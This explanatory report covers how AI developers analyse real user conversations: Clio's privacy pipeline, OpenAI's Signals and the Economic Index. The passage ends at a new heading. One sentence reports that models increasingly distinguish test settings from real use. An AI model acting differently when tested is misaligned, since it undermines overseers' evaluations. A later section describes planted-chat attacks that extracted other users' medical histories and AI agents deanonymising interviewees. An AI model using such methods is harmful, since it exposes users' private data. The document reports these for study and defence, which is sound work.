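# How frontier AI developers study the real use of their models, and whether it changes what they build

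## What is usage research, and which criticism is it measured against?

Usage research is the study of how people use an AI model after its release. Researchers draw on real conversations, surveys, interviews, or experiments with users. Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that train some of the most capable models available. Since late 2024 they have published usage research on their own products.

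Scholars in law, philosophy and computer science have for years criticized work on AI safety for examining the model and leaving out everything around it. According to this sociotechnical critique, harm and safety depend on the people, institutions and power around a system, so testing the model alone is not enough to assess them. Whether a company's research on its users answers the critique depends on what the studies examine and what the company does with the results.

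### From training to release

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model inside a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides its development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a "base model" with broad abilities that is hard to control. In post-training, engineers make it useful by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. They alternate between this work and testing until the results meet their specification. Next they add the rest of the product, such as the chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. They then release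 the product, and afterwards they monitor and update it.

Before release, testers mainly use benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to produce harmful output. Both methods find real faults, but neither can show what millions of people will do with the product.

The simplest reason to study real use is that tests find only the problems somebody thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) made this point when it introduced the analysis tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Unlike brakes, a chatbot also has no fixed purpose to guide the search for problems. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a workaround in which developers imagine likely users and walk through the steps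 each would take, but adds that this cannot replace the study of actual use.

Rare events are another problem. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily.

Some harms take time to appear. A single late-night chat with a lonely person may look kind and harmless, but its transcript can't show whether a year of such chats leaves that person lonelier. Weidinger and colleagues mention the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it. Models also increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so good behaviour in tests has become weaker evidence about behaviour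 outside them.

One drawback of studying people after release is that it comes late. Weidinger and colleagues cite Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's makers can still change its direction early on but know little about its effects, and have less room to change it by the time they know more. Developers can update a model that is already in use, which eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because a study of users begins only after someone has decided to release the model.

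### What usage research is not

Anthropic says its Societal Impacts team measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and uses the results to improve the company's models and products. Its work shows some of the field's range. Nearly 81,000 users accepted the team's invitation to explain what they want from AI and what they fear. The team has also analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision, to see how much freedom people give them.

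Misuse enforcement, in which staff search for accounts that break the company's rules and ban them, can look much like usage research from outside. The two can even share a tool. Tamkin and colleagues report that theirs uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, which Anthropic then banned. But enforcement staff check whether a particular account broke a rule, while usage researchers study what large numbers of people are doing, most of whom break no rule.

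Usage research is harder to distinguish from product analytics. Developers routinely gather user feedback, track performance and fix problems. A product team wants to know whether a feature works and whether people come back, while a usage researcher may ask whether coming back is good for them. Both can work from the same data, so whether the work is published is probably the best practical way to tell them apart. Companies have a reason not to publish, though, because competitors can learn from usage data who their customers are.

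Usage research also differs from training on users' chats, because training changes the model directly, while research leaves it unchanged until somebody acts on a finding. A company can do either without the other. When Tamkin and colleagues published in December 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to analyse aggregated, anonymised conversations, but by default it did not train its generative models on them.

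### The argument before the studies

The texts that set out the sociotechnical critique date from 2019 to early 2024. They record how the argument developed but do not assess the developers' large usage studies, which came later.

The oldest criticism was aimed at computer scientists who were trying to build fair algorithms, not chatbots. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticized abstraction, the habit of treating a program as a black box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Abstraction is useful in programming, but they argued that applying it to fairness is a category error, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, not of the tools used in them.

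Their running example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will appear in court. The designers may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the racial gap in treatment will stay below some figure. But a judge reads the score and makes the decision. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups, a gap of zero. If the judge overrules one in ten recommendations for release in only one group, that group's detention rate rises to 37 per cent, even though the software's outputs have not changed. Anyone who wants to know whether defendants are treated fairly therefore has to study the judge's decisions.

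Selbst and colleagues called this the framing trap and named four more. Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool from one setting to another as if the two were alike. The formalism trap is reducing a contested idea to a formula. For example, ProPublica journalists showed that the error rates of a risk score called COMPAS differed between groups, its makers answered that it was equally accurate across groups, and no one could settle mathematically which of these fairness required. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a tool changes the people around it. For example, a court that sees a score for dangerousness may start to neglect the other purposes of punishment, which have no score. The solutionism trap is never asking whether to build the tool at all.

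Weidinger and colleagues applied this thinking to generative AI from inside a frontier developer, as all thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind. They proposed three layers of evaluation: what the system can produce (capability), what happens to the person using it (human interaction), and what happens to society, the economy and the environment (systemic impact). For misinformation, a capability test can count a model's false statements. Whether anybody believes them depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output clearly, so researchers need experiments with people. Whether the public loses trust in shared media depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions, so experiments on single users will not reveal it.

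They then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of by 10 October 2023 and sorted the evaluations by layer. Most tested capabilities, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. The researchers did not assume their collection was complete, but the imbalance was large enough that a few missing papers would be unlikely to reverse it.

"AI Safety on Whose Terms?", an article that the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published in *Science* in 2023, drew attention to the question of who gets to define safety. According to the summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argue that the prevailing technical agenda cannot settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern a technology that may transform society, and that the values of many different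 stakeholders have to count. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, presents the article as a case against a *narrow* technical approach. At a workshop that Stanford HAI (2024) wrote up, he called for combining technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in places like spam filters. Their best example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email itself can be an ordinary request to click a link before a deadline. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model could not refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write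 ordinary ones. They also thought that a company hosting its own model could identify malicious users fairly well after the fact, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than any single request. But they could find no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, since developers published so little about it.

An early reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected to the blanket statement, arguing that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they say a model should refuse whatever the context. They also say that red-teaming and training models to refuse have their uses, and they limit their claim mainly to misuse. The sociotechnical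 critique needs only the weaker claim that tests of a model leave out something important, which nobody in this exchange denies.

Critics have continued to make this case. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron in its conclusion. The report's 2026 edition partly concedes the complaint by warning of an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and usefulness or risk in the world. *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), whose title refers to a common score for a classifier's accuracy, sorts most AI safety research into three categories, none of which would include a study of what users do: efforts to make components more reliable, efforts to raise the standards that components must meet, and audits and paperwork that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

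### Four demands

Boiled down, the critique asks four things of a developer:

1. Study the system in use, with the people who really use it.
2. Study effects outside the chat, including effects on people who never open the product.
3. Let affected people help decide what researchers measure and what counts as harm.
4. Give the findings power over decisions.

Developers have an advantage in studying use because they hold the conversations. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that this data also puts companies in a key position to investigate wider effects, but they thought governments and independent groups were often better placed to do so. A chat log may show that someone asked for help with a cover letter, but it won't show whether she got the job or what happened to the other applicants.

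The demand for a say in the research is the only one that data cannot satisfy. Selbst and colleagues observed that the people who live with a technology's effects often have little voice in its design, while groups with access to the researchers get their concerns heard. They borrowed the term "rhetorical closure" for what can follow, when experts redefine a problem as one they can solve, solve it, and move on. A developer that chose its own questions about its own users could do this in good faith. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a threshold for "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair deliberation that includes those affected.

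For evaluations to have power over decisions, they said, results must arrive in time to influence a decision and reach the people who make it. The evaluators need staff, computing resources and clear responsibility, and they should be separate from the people who build the system. If they find a risk, the organisation must be able to delay or stop a release, or suspend a product already on the market. *Unsafe at any AUC* adds senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses, and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", people who are pathologically critical.

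Usage research can't address one item on the critics' list, the solutionism trap, which concerns whether to build a system in the first place. A study of a system's users can at most inform decisions about the next system.

### From 2020 to the first large study

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), The Verge's profile of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, begins in May 2020. Deep Ganguli, then research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had just learned of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. He was worried because the model did things he had not thought possible and he saw no sign in the data that progress would slow. Ganguli later moved to Anthropic, which has since brought its Societal Impacts team and two others together in the Anthropic Institute.

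After ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, outsiders still had little evidence of how people used it. Two public collections of chats, LMSYS in 2023 and WildChat in 2024, helped somewhat, but both were skewed. Tamkin and colleagues found that LMSYS had more conversations that tested the limits of models, and that WildChat contained many requests for image generator prompts.

Their own study, with Ganguli as last author, came out in December 2024. It covered a random sample of one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and left out business customers. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10 per cent of conversations. Much smaller categories included requests for help with dreams and for a game master to run tabletop adventures.

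The authors also gave four reasons why providers had published so little about usage until then. Users confide personal and business secrets, reading their chats can distress staff, competitors might benefit from the results, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Anthropic had Claude read the chats instead.

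## How can a company analyse millions of conversations without reading them?

Anthropic Insights uses a chain of programs, most of them calls to Claude, instead of a human reader. Each program passes on less detail than it received, and the analyst at the end sees only the names and sizes of groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues published the design in 2024, along with the instructions they gave Claude. Those instructions have stayed substantially the same, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which documents a pilot project with outside researchers.

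### From a chat to a line on a screen

Marta Oduya, an invented user, owns a bakery in Leith, Edinburgh. She tells Claude that the bakery's cellar has flooded and that she can't pay the March rent on time. She wants a polite letter to her landlord, Mr Baird, asking for six more weeks. Claude writes it, then revises it when she asks for a warmer tone.

A conversation enters the analysis only if a random sample picks it. Analysts can sample conversations directly, which gives short and long chats the same chance of being picked. They can also sample Claude's individual replies and keep each conversation only once, which makes long chats more likely to be picked because they contain more replies. Sometimes they narrow the sample first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff had Claude identify which conversations related to American politics or voting, and analysed only those.

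Claude then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each sampled conversation. A simple program can handle some facets, such as the number of messages. Others need a language model, such as what task the user wants done or how worrying the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2024 Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, for these. For open questions, the engineers told it to answer in at most two sentences, to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns, and to assume neither good nor bad faith. They also wrote the opening words of the answer for the model to complete. The answer for Marta's conversation might read: "The user's overall request for the assistant is to draft a letter asking a landlord to postpone rent after a flood at a small business." It doesn't mention Leith, the bakery's owner or Mr Baird.

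Next, a different kind of model turns that sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The model has been trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, so a program can treat the numbers as coordinates and measure how far apart two sentences are. Marta's sentence is close to a request for a letter about a landlord's broken boiler and far from a request to fix Python code. The embedding is based only on the sentence, so which conversations end up near Marta's depends on how the analyst worded the facet. If the analyst had asked about the user's style of prompting, hers might have been grouped with conversations in which people ask for a second draft.

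A method called k-means then sorts the sentences into clusters. The analyst picks the number of clusters, k, and the program places that many centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose four points lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. At first only the point at 1 belongs to the left-hand centre, and the other three belong to the right-hand centre, which moves to their average, 7. The point at 2 is now closer to the left-hand centre, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and no more points switch. The arithmetic is the same for the sentences, though each of their points has 768 numbers instead of one.

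Real conversations shade into one another without clear boundaries. K-means divides them into clusters anyway, and Tamkin and colleagues found that this worked surprisingly well. They may use many thousands of clusters for a large sample, but they keep the exact numbers secret because a spammer could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, names the clusters. It receives 50 random summaries from inside a cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Marta's cluster might be called "Draft letters to landlords about rent and repairs". If the cluster contains 400 conversations, there is a one in eight chance that the naming model received the summary of hers.

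A thousand clusters are too many to scan, so Claude builds a hierarchy above them. The program turns the clusters' names and descriptions into embeddings and uses these to group the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list may be too long for Claude to process at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. Each level is smaller than the one below by the same factor, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)). With 1,000 clusters at the bottom (n_base), 10 categories at the top (n_top) and three levels (L), the factor is one tenth, so the middle level has 100 categories.

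Analysts see the clusters as dots on a map or as headings in a tree. They can colour the clusters by language or by the share of requests that Claude refused, and watch a group grow over time. Marta's conversation is now a tiny part of one line, "Draft letters to landlords about rent and repairs", with a percentage beside it. A function called "traces" opens example conversations, but Anthropic limits it to public or synthetic data and to staff with an authorised need, such as those who enforce its rules.

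Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes) would cost $48.81. Answering the facet questions accounted for $45.00 of that, naming the clusters for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for six cents. At that rate, a million conversations would cost less than $500. Anthropic's researchers can therefore afford to reword a question and run it again, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes them doing so many times over several weeks. They need to do this because a badly phrased question puts conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can open the conversations to catch the mistake.

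### Four barriers

The system has to hide private information, which for Tamkin and colleagues means anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

Four safeguards are meant to keep private information out of the results. The first was applied to Marta's conversation when Claude left out the proper nouns. After the clustering, a program discards every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts, so it would discard a cluster of 500 chats in which one person describes the same unusual lawsuit. Claude is then told again to omit private information when it names the surviving clusters. Finally, another call to Claude rates each name and description for privacy, and the program deletes the clusters that score too low.

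The rating runs from 1, for text that singles out a person, to 5, the safest. A request for a jingle for a named start-up scores 2. A score of 3, where the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people, is acceptable. The scale measures how easily someone could be identified, not how sensitive the subject is. In one example the engineers wrote for the rating model, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person.

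To test the barriers, the researchers applied this rating to 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations, or some 500, scored 1 or 2, meaning they could have identified a person or an organisation. After the summaries, the figure was about 1.5 per cent, or 75 conversations. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The researchers had also checked the rating model on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which they had altered to include invented private details. It classified 98 per cent correctly.

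The drop from 10 per cent to nothing is impressive, but Claude was grading text that Claude had written. The same rating is also used to decide which clusters to delete, so a type of leak that Claude misses would get past both the deletion step and the audit. The 5,000 chats were also ordinary ones, and the researchers did not add any written to make the system leak.

Statisticians have stricter privacy standards than this. Under k-anonymity, each person's record must match at least k−1 others in every feature that could identify someone. Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the published results. The researcher adds random noise so that including or removing one person changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) sets the limit. With ε at 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the published result reveals very little about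 whether any particular person was in the data.

Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees difficult to apply because their system produces descriptions in free text. A random 7 can be added to a count of 1,200, but there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence about letters to landlords. They therefore used several imperfect safeguards and measured how much private information got through.

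### Planted chats and motivated intruders

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) showed a weakness that the audit had missed. An attacker could submit chats designed to make the system reveal something about another user's chat. In tests on synthetic medical conversations, the attack extracted the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The model meant to catch private details failed to detect major leaks.

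The privacy consultant who blogs as Ted points out in *Research highlight* that the team ran its attack in laboratory conditions, with no real user's data at risk. The same team also attacked Urania, a system that Google built for the same purpose with differential privacy. Ted reports that Urania resisted far better, even with ε at 25. At that setting the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the noise protected people much better in practice than the mathematics guaranteed. Ted accepts that Anthropic might not need differential privacy, given its random sampling and its probable controls on access. But Ted objects that Anthropic presented the design as private in itself and never specified which attackers it was meant to withstand.

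Anthropic published such a specification in August 2026, together with a test of it. The attacker is based on the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source, but also has access to the best AI models. The attacker succeeds by linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, or by learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation. Narrowing the search to a handful of people can be enough, depending on the subject. Anthropic worries much less about narrowing a cluster about swimming to twenty people than about doing the same for a cluster about ending a relationship.

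Anthropic doesn't count every leak as a harm. If a table reports that, of 100 conversations, 70 per cent showed low frustration and 29 per cent medium, anyone can work out that the remaining one was "high", even though the program suppressed that category for being too small. Anthropic treats this as a problem only if it leads to one of the harms on its list.

It also considers planted chats, and calls the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker wouldn't know when a study was running or what it was about, because Anthropic publishes the dates only afterwards. The planted chats would have to be picked in the random sample, form a cluster that meets the minimum size, and get past the automated review and the staff who now check every cluster by hand before its release. Sampling is probably the best of these defences. If Claude handled 100 million conversations during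 a study and Anthropic sampled 250,000 of them, the victim's chat would have a one in 400 chance of being included, and an attacker who needed ten planted chats in the sample would have to submit about 4,000. The automated review is a weaker defence, because Annamalai and colleagues found it unreliable.

Anthropic gave its threat model and the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab's team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify users or otherwise break the threat model, but did not succeed. They did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description kept phrases peculiar to that software. Anthropic says this didn't break its rules because the link didn't reveal who was using the project. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially,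 make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and try the Imperial team's method itself on future releases.

The Imperial team's two weeks without success are decent evidence that a skilled outsider can't easily identify people from the published clusters. But the team worked only from published material, so its result doesn't settle the dispute about planted chats.

Publishing people's own words is much riskier. Anthropic has also released full transcripts of interviews about AI with scientists, creative professionals and other workers. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents could re-identify some of these participants. Anthropic relied on their consent, but the interviewer had assured workers that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could reasonably have taken this to mean the published data would be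 anonymous.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by sorting messages into categories fixed in advance instead of asking a model to describe them. The sample held 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the Harvard economist David Deming was also on the team.

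In February 2026 OpenAI turned the study into Signals, a public dataset that it updates regularly. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, an internal language model first removes identifying details from each message, and the system cuts the link to the user's account. Language models instructed to act as classifiers then choose labels from fixed lists.

If Marta had written to ChatGPT instead, her request would probably be classified as work-related, with "Writing" as its topic and "Doing" as its purpose. "Doing" covers requests to produce something, "Asking" covers requests for information or advice, and "Expressing" covers everything else. Another classifier would match her request to an entry in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and the activities they involve. The classifiers label one message at a time, but they also receive up to ten earlier messages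 from the conversation, because a message like "make it warmer" means little alone. To check the labels without opening private chats, the researchers compared them with human judgements on WildChat, the public collection whose users had agreed to share their conversations.

A closed list can't reveal anything its makers didn't think of. OpenAI's analysts wouldn't learn from these labels that people write to their landlords about floods, and a network of spam accounts would be counted under "Writing". The advantage is that the categories stay the same from month to month, whereas Anthropic Insights will produce different clusters when run twice on the same data.

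Fixed categories also produce simple counts, the kind of data that differential privacy handles best. Signals adds calibrated noise to its statistics and omits groups that are too small. In its report on the launch, OpenAI (2026) says that it classifies data "stripped of all personally identifying information". That is a strong claim, because a language model removes the information. In Anthropic's audit, about 1.5 per cent of summaries could still identify someone after Claude was told to leave out identifying details.

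The 2025 study also compared what people in different occupations ask for, which required data about the users themselves. The researchers matched a sample of users to employment and education data inside a "data clean room". United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes this as a secure environment that accepts only pre-approved queries and returns results only for groups of 100 or more users. A researcher could learn how managers as a group use ChatGPT at work but could not look up a particular manager.

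### What users agreed to

Tamkin and colleagues raise several objections to their own tool. The four barriers might all miss the same detail. A cluster could reveal something damaging about a whole community even if every individual is well hidden. A suspicious-looking cluster might also contain innocent users, so Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on clusters.

They also worry that someone could use the tool for surveillance. To guard against this, they limit who may use it and how much data it keeps, and the 2024 version did not support analysis by geography. Field mentions another check, an internal chat channel called Clio Alerts that automatically posts what each team is doing with the tool, and Ganguli says he often stares at it.

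The last objection they consider is that some people will find the whole idea invasive, however well the barriers work. They try to address this by being open. They published the design and results and consulted civil society groups, whose comments led them to test more languages and explain the privacy measures more clearly. They add that the clustering techniques were already widely available, so they had to justify only the use of these techniques on conversations with an AI assistant. They think the social benefit and privacy protections justify it.

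Anthropic tells users about the tool but relies on its general privacy policy for permission, so Marta would not have agreed to any particular study. People who take part in its interviews do agree separately, and Anthropic tells them that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

These privacy protections don't cover everything the company does with chats. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version for the safety team, whose results can be traced to individual accounts. That version skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy rating, and a small number of authorised staff may then read the flagged conversations. Staff also read 200 conversations in 2024 to check the tool's summaries, and half of those were random chats that no safety system had flagged.

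Both companies leave large groups of users out of their published figures:

| | Anthropic Insights | OpenAI Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Left out of the 2024 study and the 2026 pilot | Left out of the data on individual plans |
| People who refuse training on their chats | Left out of the 2026 Claude Code sample; no such limit stated for Claude.ai | Left out |
| Other exclusions | Accounts under "zero retention" agreements | Users who say they are under 18, deleted chats, banned or deactivated accounts |

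The business exclusion protects confidential work, but it means these figures show little about how companies use AI internally, though OpenAI now publishes separate data on organisations. Signals also leaves out minors, so it can't show how teenagers use ChatGPT.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on training with users' chats have become more alike since 2024. Anthropic did not train on users' chats by default in 2024. It updated its consumer terms in August 2025, and people on its individual plans can now let it use their chats to improve its models. OpenAI may train on what consumers type or upload unless they opt out, according to ConductAtlas' *AI model training on conversation data*, a machine-written summary of OpenAI's US privacy policy. In May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change that lets people who use ChatGPT without logging in opt out through the settings menu as well as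 a web link.

In a June 2026 DuckDuckGo survey of US adults, 58 per cent were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their chats, and only 14 per cent mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the result.

ChatGPT users who opt out of having their conversations used for training are also excluded from Signals, but Claude users who opt out may still be counted in studies of Claude.ai, as part of the percentage reported for a cluster.

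## What have the studies of work and the economy found?

In February 2025 Anthropic launched the Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that sorts conversations with Claude into the categories of official job statistics. Statistics offices count the people in each occupation, such as secretaries, paralegals and bakers, and record what they earn. A cluster called "Draft letters to landlords about rent and repairs" is of little use to an economist because no statistics office counts such letters.

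### From a letter to a job statistic

O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations, breaks each occupation down into tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Claude matches each conversation to one task from a list of 17,659. The paper uses the results to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI. Each occupation belongs to one of 22 major groups, so Anthropic can count conversations by task, occupation or group and compare the totals with official figures on jobs and pay.

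Marta Oduya's request for more time to pay the bakery's rent would probably match the secretarial task of composing routine correspondence, and so count towards "Office and Administrative Support", although she is a baker. The Index measures the kinds of work people bring to Claude, but provides much less information about who those people are. Until January 2026 it also didn't separate work from personal use, so a teenager's fan fiction could count as a professional writer's task.

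Claude then sorts the conversation into one of five patterns. Three count as augmentation: the user learns something, works through the task with Claude, or has Claude check existing work. The other two count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. In a "feedback loop", Claude does the task and the user asks for changes. Anthropic's example is a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual.

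Marta asked for a letter and then for a warmer tone, so her conversation was probably a feedback loop, which counts as automation. If she had rewritten the opening herself and gone over it with Claude, the conversation would have counted as augmentation, even if she had sent Mr Baird the same letter. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called such distinctions "subtle and emerging right now" when the Index came out. "Automation" here also doesn't mean that a job has been lost, since nobody was ever paid to write Marta's letters.

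### Six reports in sixteen months

The first report drew on about a million Claude conversations from one week. Computing and mathematics, mostly software engineering, accounted for 37.2 per cent of them, and arts, design and media, mostly writing and editing, for 10.3 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) pointed out that the high share for computing could simply reflect Claude's popularity with programmers. In about 4 per cent of occupations, the conversations covered at least three quarters of the tasks.

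A second report followed in March 2025, and a third in September added data on geography and business customers. Anthropic scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the country's use is in proportion to that population. Richer countries generally score higher. Denmark, for example, scored 2.1 in November 2025.

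The business data came from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic classified 77 per cent of API use as automation, against about 50 per cent of use on Claude.ai. Part of that gap comes from the method, because a program that sends Claude a thousand invoices can't discuss them, and the transcript doesn't show whether an employee checks the results afterwards. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives the same two shares as about 70 and 40 per cent, so the figures also depend on how people process the published data.

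The January 2026 report, in which Anthropic (2026) looked back over the first year, gives these shares for Claude.ai:

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

The share of directive conversations, in which users hand over whole tasks, rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in September. This suggested that users were quickly learning to delegate, but three months later the share had fallen to 32 per cent. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between chats, may have led people to work more collaboratively. It still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, but three separate weeks of data are weak evidence for a trend.

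The January report also introduced five "primitives", basic measures that Claude estimates from each transcript:

- how complex the task is
- how much skill the user's request and Claude's answer involve
- how much autonomy the user gives Claude
- whether the purpose is work, study or personal
- whether Claude succeeded

Whether Claude succeeds at a task matters most for economic forecasts. Claude completed most tasks, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer, and the long tasks would save the most time. Once Anthropic allowed for failures, it cut its forecast of productivity gains roughly in half, as The Decoder reported. The forecast fell because Anthropic corrected its method, not because users' behaviour had changed. The revised forecast also relies on Claude's judgement of its own work, and a transcript often ends before anybody knows whether the code ran.

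Anthropic also used these measures to consider what would be left of a job if Claude took over the tasks it already handles. Travel agents would lose complicated planning and keep ticket purchases and payments, so their work would become less skilled. Property managers, by contrast, would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. This is a thought experiment, because employers might well reorganise the jobs instead.

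The same report predicted that use per person would even out across US states within two to five years. In its model, each state's score is raised to the power β every three months, and any β below 1 moves every state towards a score of 1. Comparing August with November gave a β of about 0.77, so a state with a score of 2 would fall to about 1.7 after three months and 1.1 after two years. Earlier technologies of similar importance took around half a century to spread that evenly. But chance errors in the August figures would produce some apparent convergence by themselves, because a state that scored too high by luck tends to score lower next time.

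The next report, "Learning curves", used data from February 2026 and found slower convergence between states and a slightly wider gap between countries, according to the Russian summary in xskill's *Anthropic Economic Index report*. Its main finding was that long-standing users' conversations succeeded about 10 per cent more often, even after the researchers allowed for differences in tasks and countries. They read this as learning by doing, which could widen inequality between workers who started early and those who didn't. Another explanation is that people who got poor results stopped using Claude, leaving those it had always suited.

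### Asking the users

In the June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with a small sample of conversations from every day. The daily samples showed how unrepresentative a single week can be. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. People asked for recipes most often at 6 p.m. and for advice on sleep at around 5 a.m.

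Anthropic also began to classify the outputs of conversations. The most common were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations used more computing power. Those about marketing managers' tasks, for example, used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. There were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Users also sent more messages in conversations about better-paid work, which suggests to Anthropic that AI is assisting these workers more than replacing them.

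The biggest addition was a survey, because it collected information that transcripts don't contain. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a random selection of up to 20 of each person's sessions, and left out anyone with fewer than five. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, which is slightly below the usual yearly rate of job loss in the US, though most respondents did the kind of work where job losses are rarer. They worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60 per cent.

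The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. They were also more likely to believe that AI had made their skills more valuable. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more. The result held when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. The sample also leans towards contented users because it leaves out infrequent ones. Only 12 per cent of respondents were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers.

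Respondents also said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated heavily to it were as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic admits that this does not rule out a loss of skill, because people can lose an ability without noticing.

### ChatGPT moves away from work

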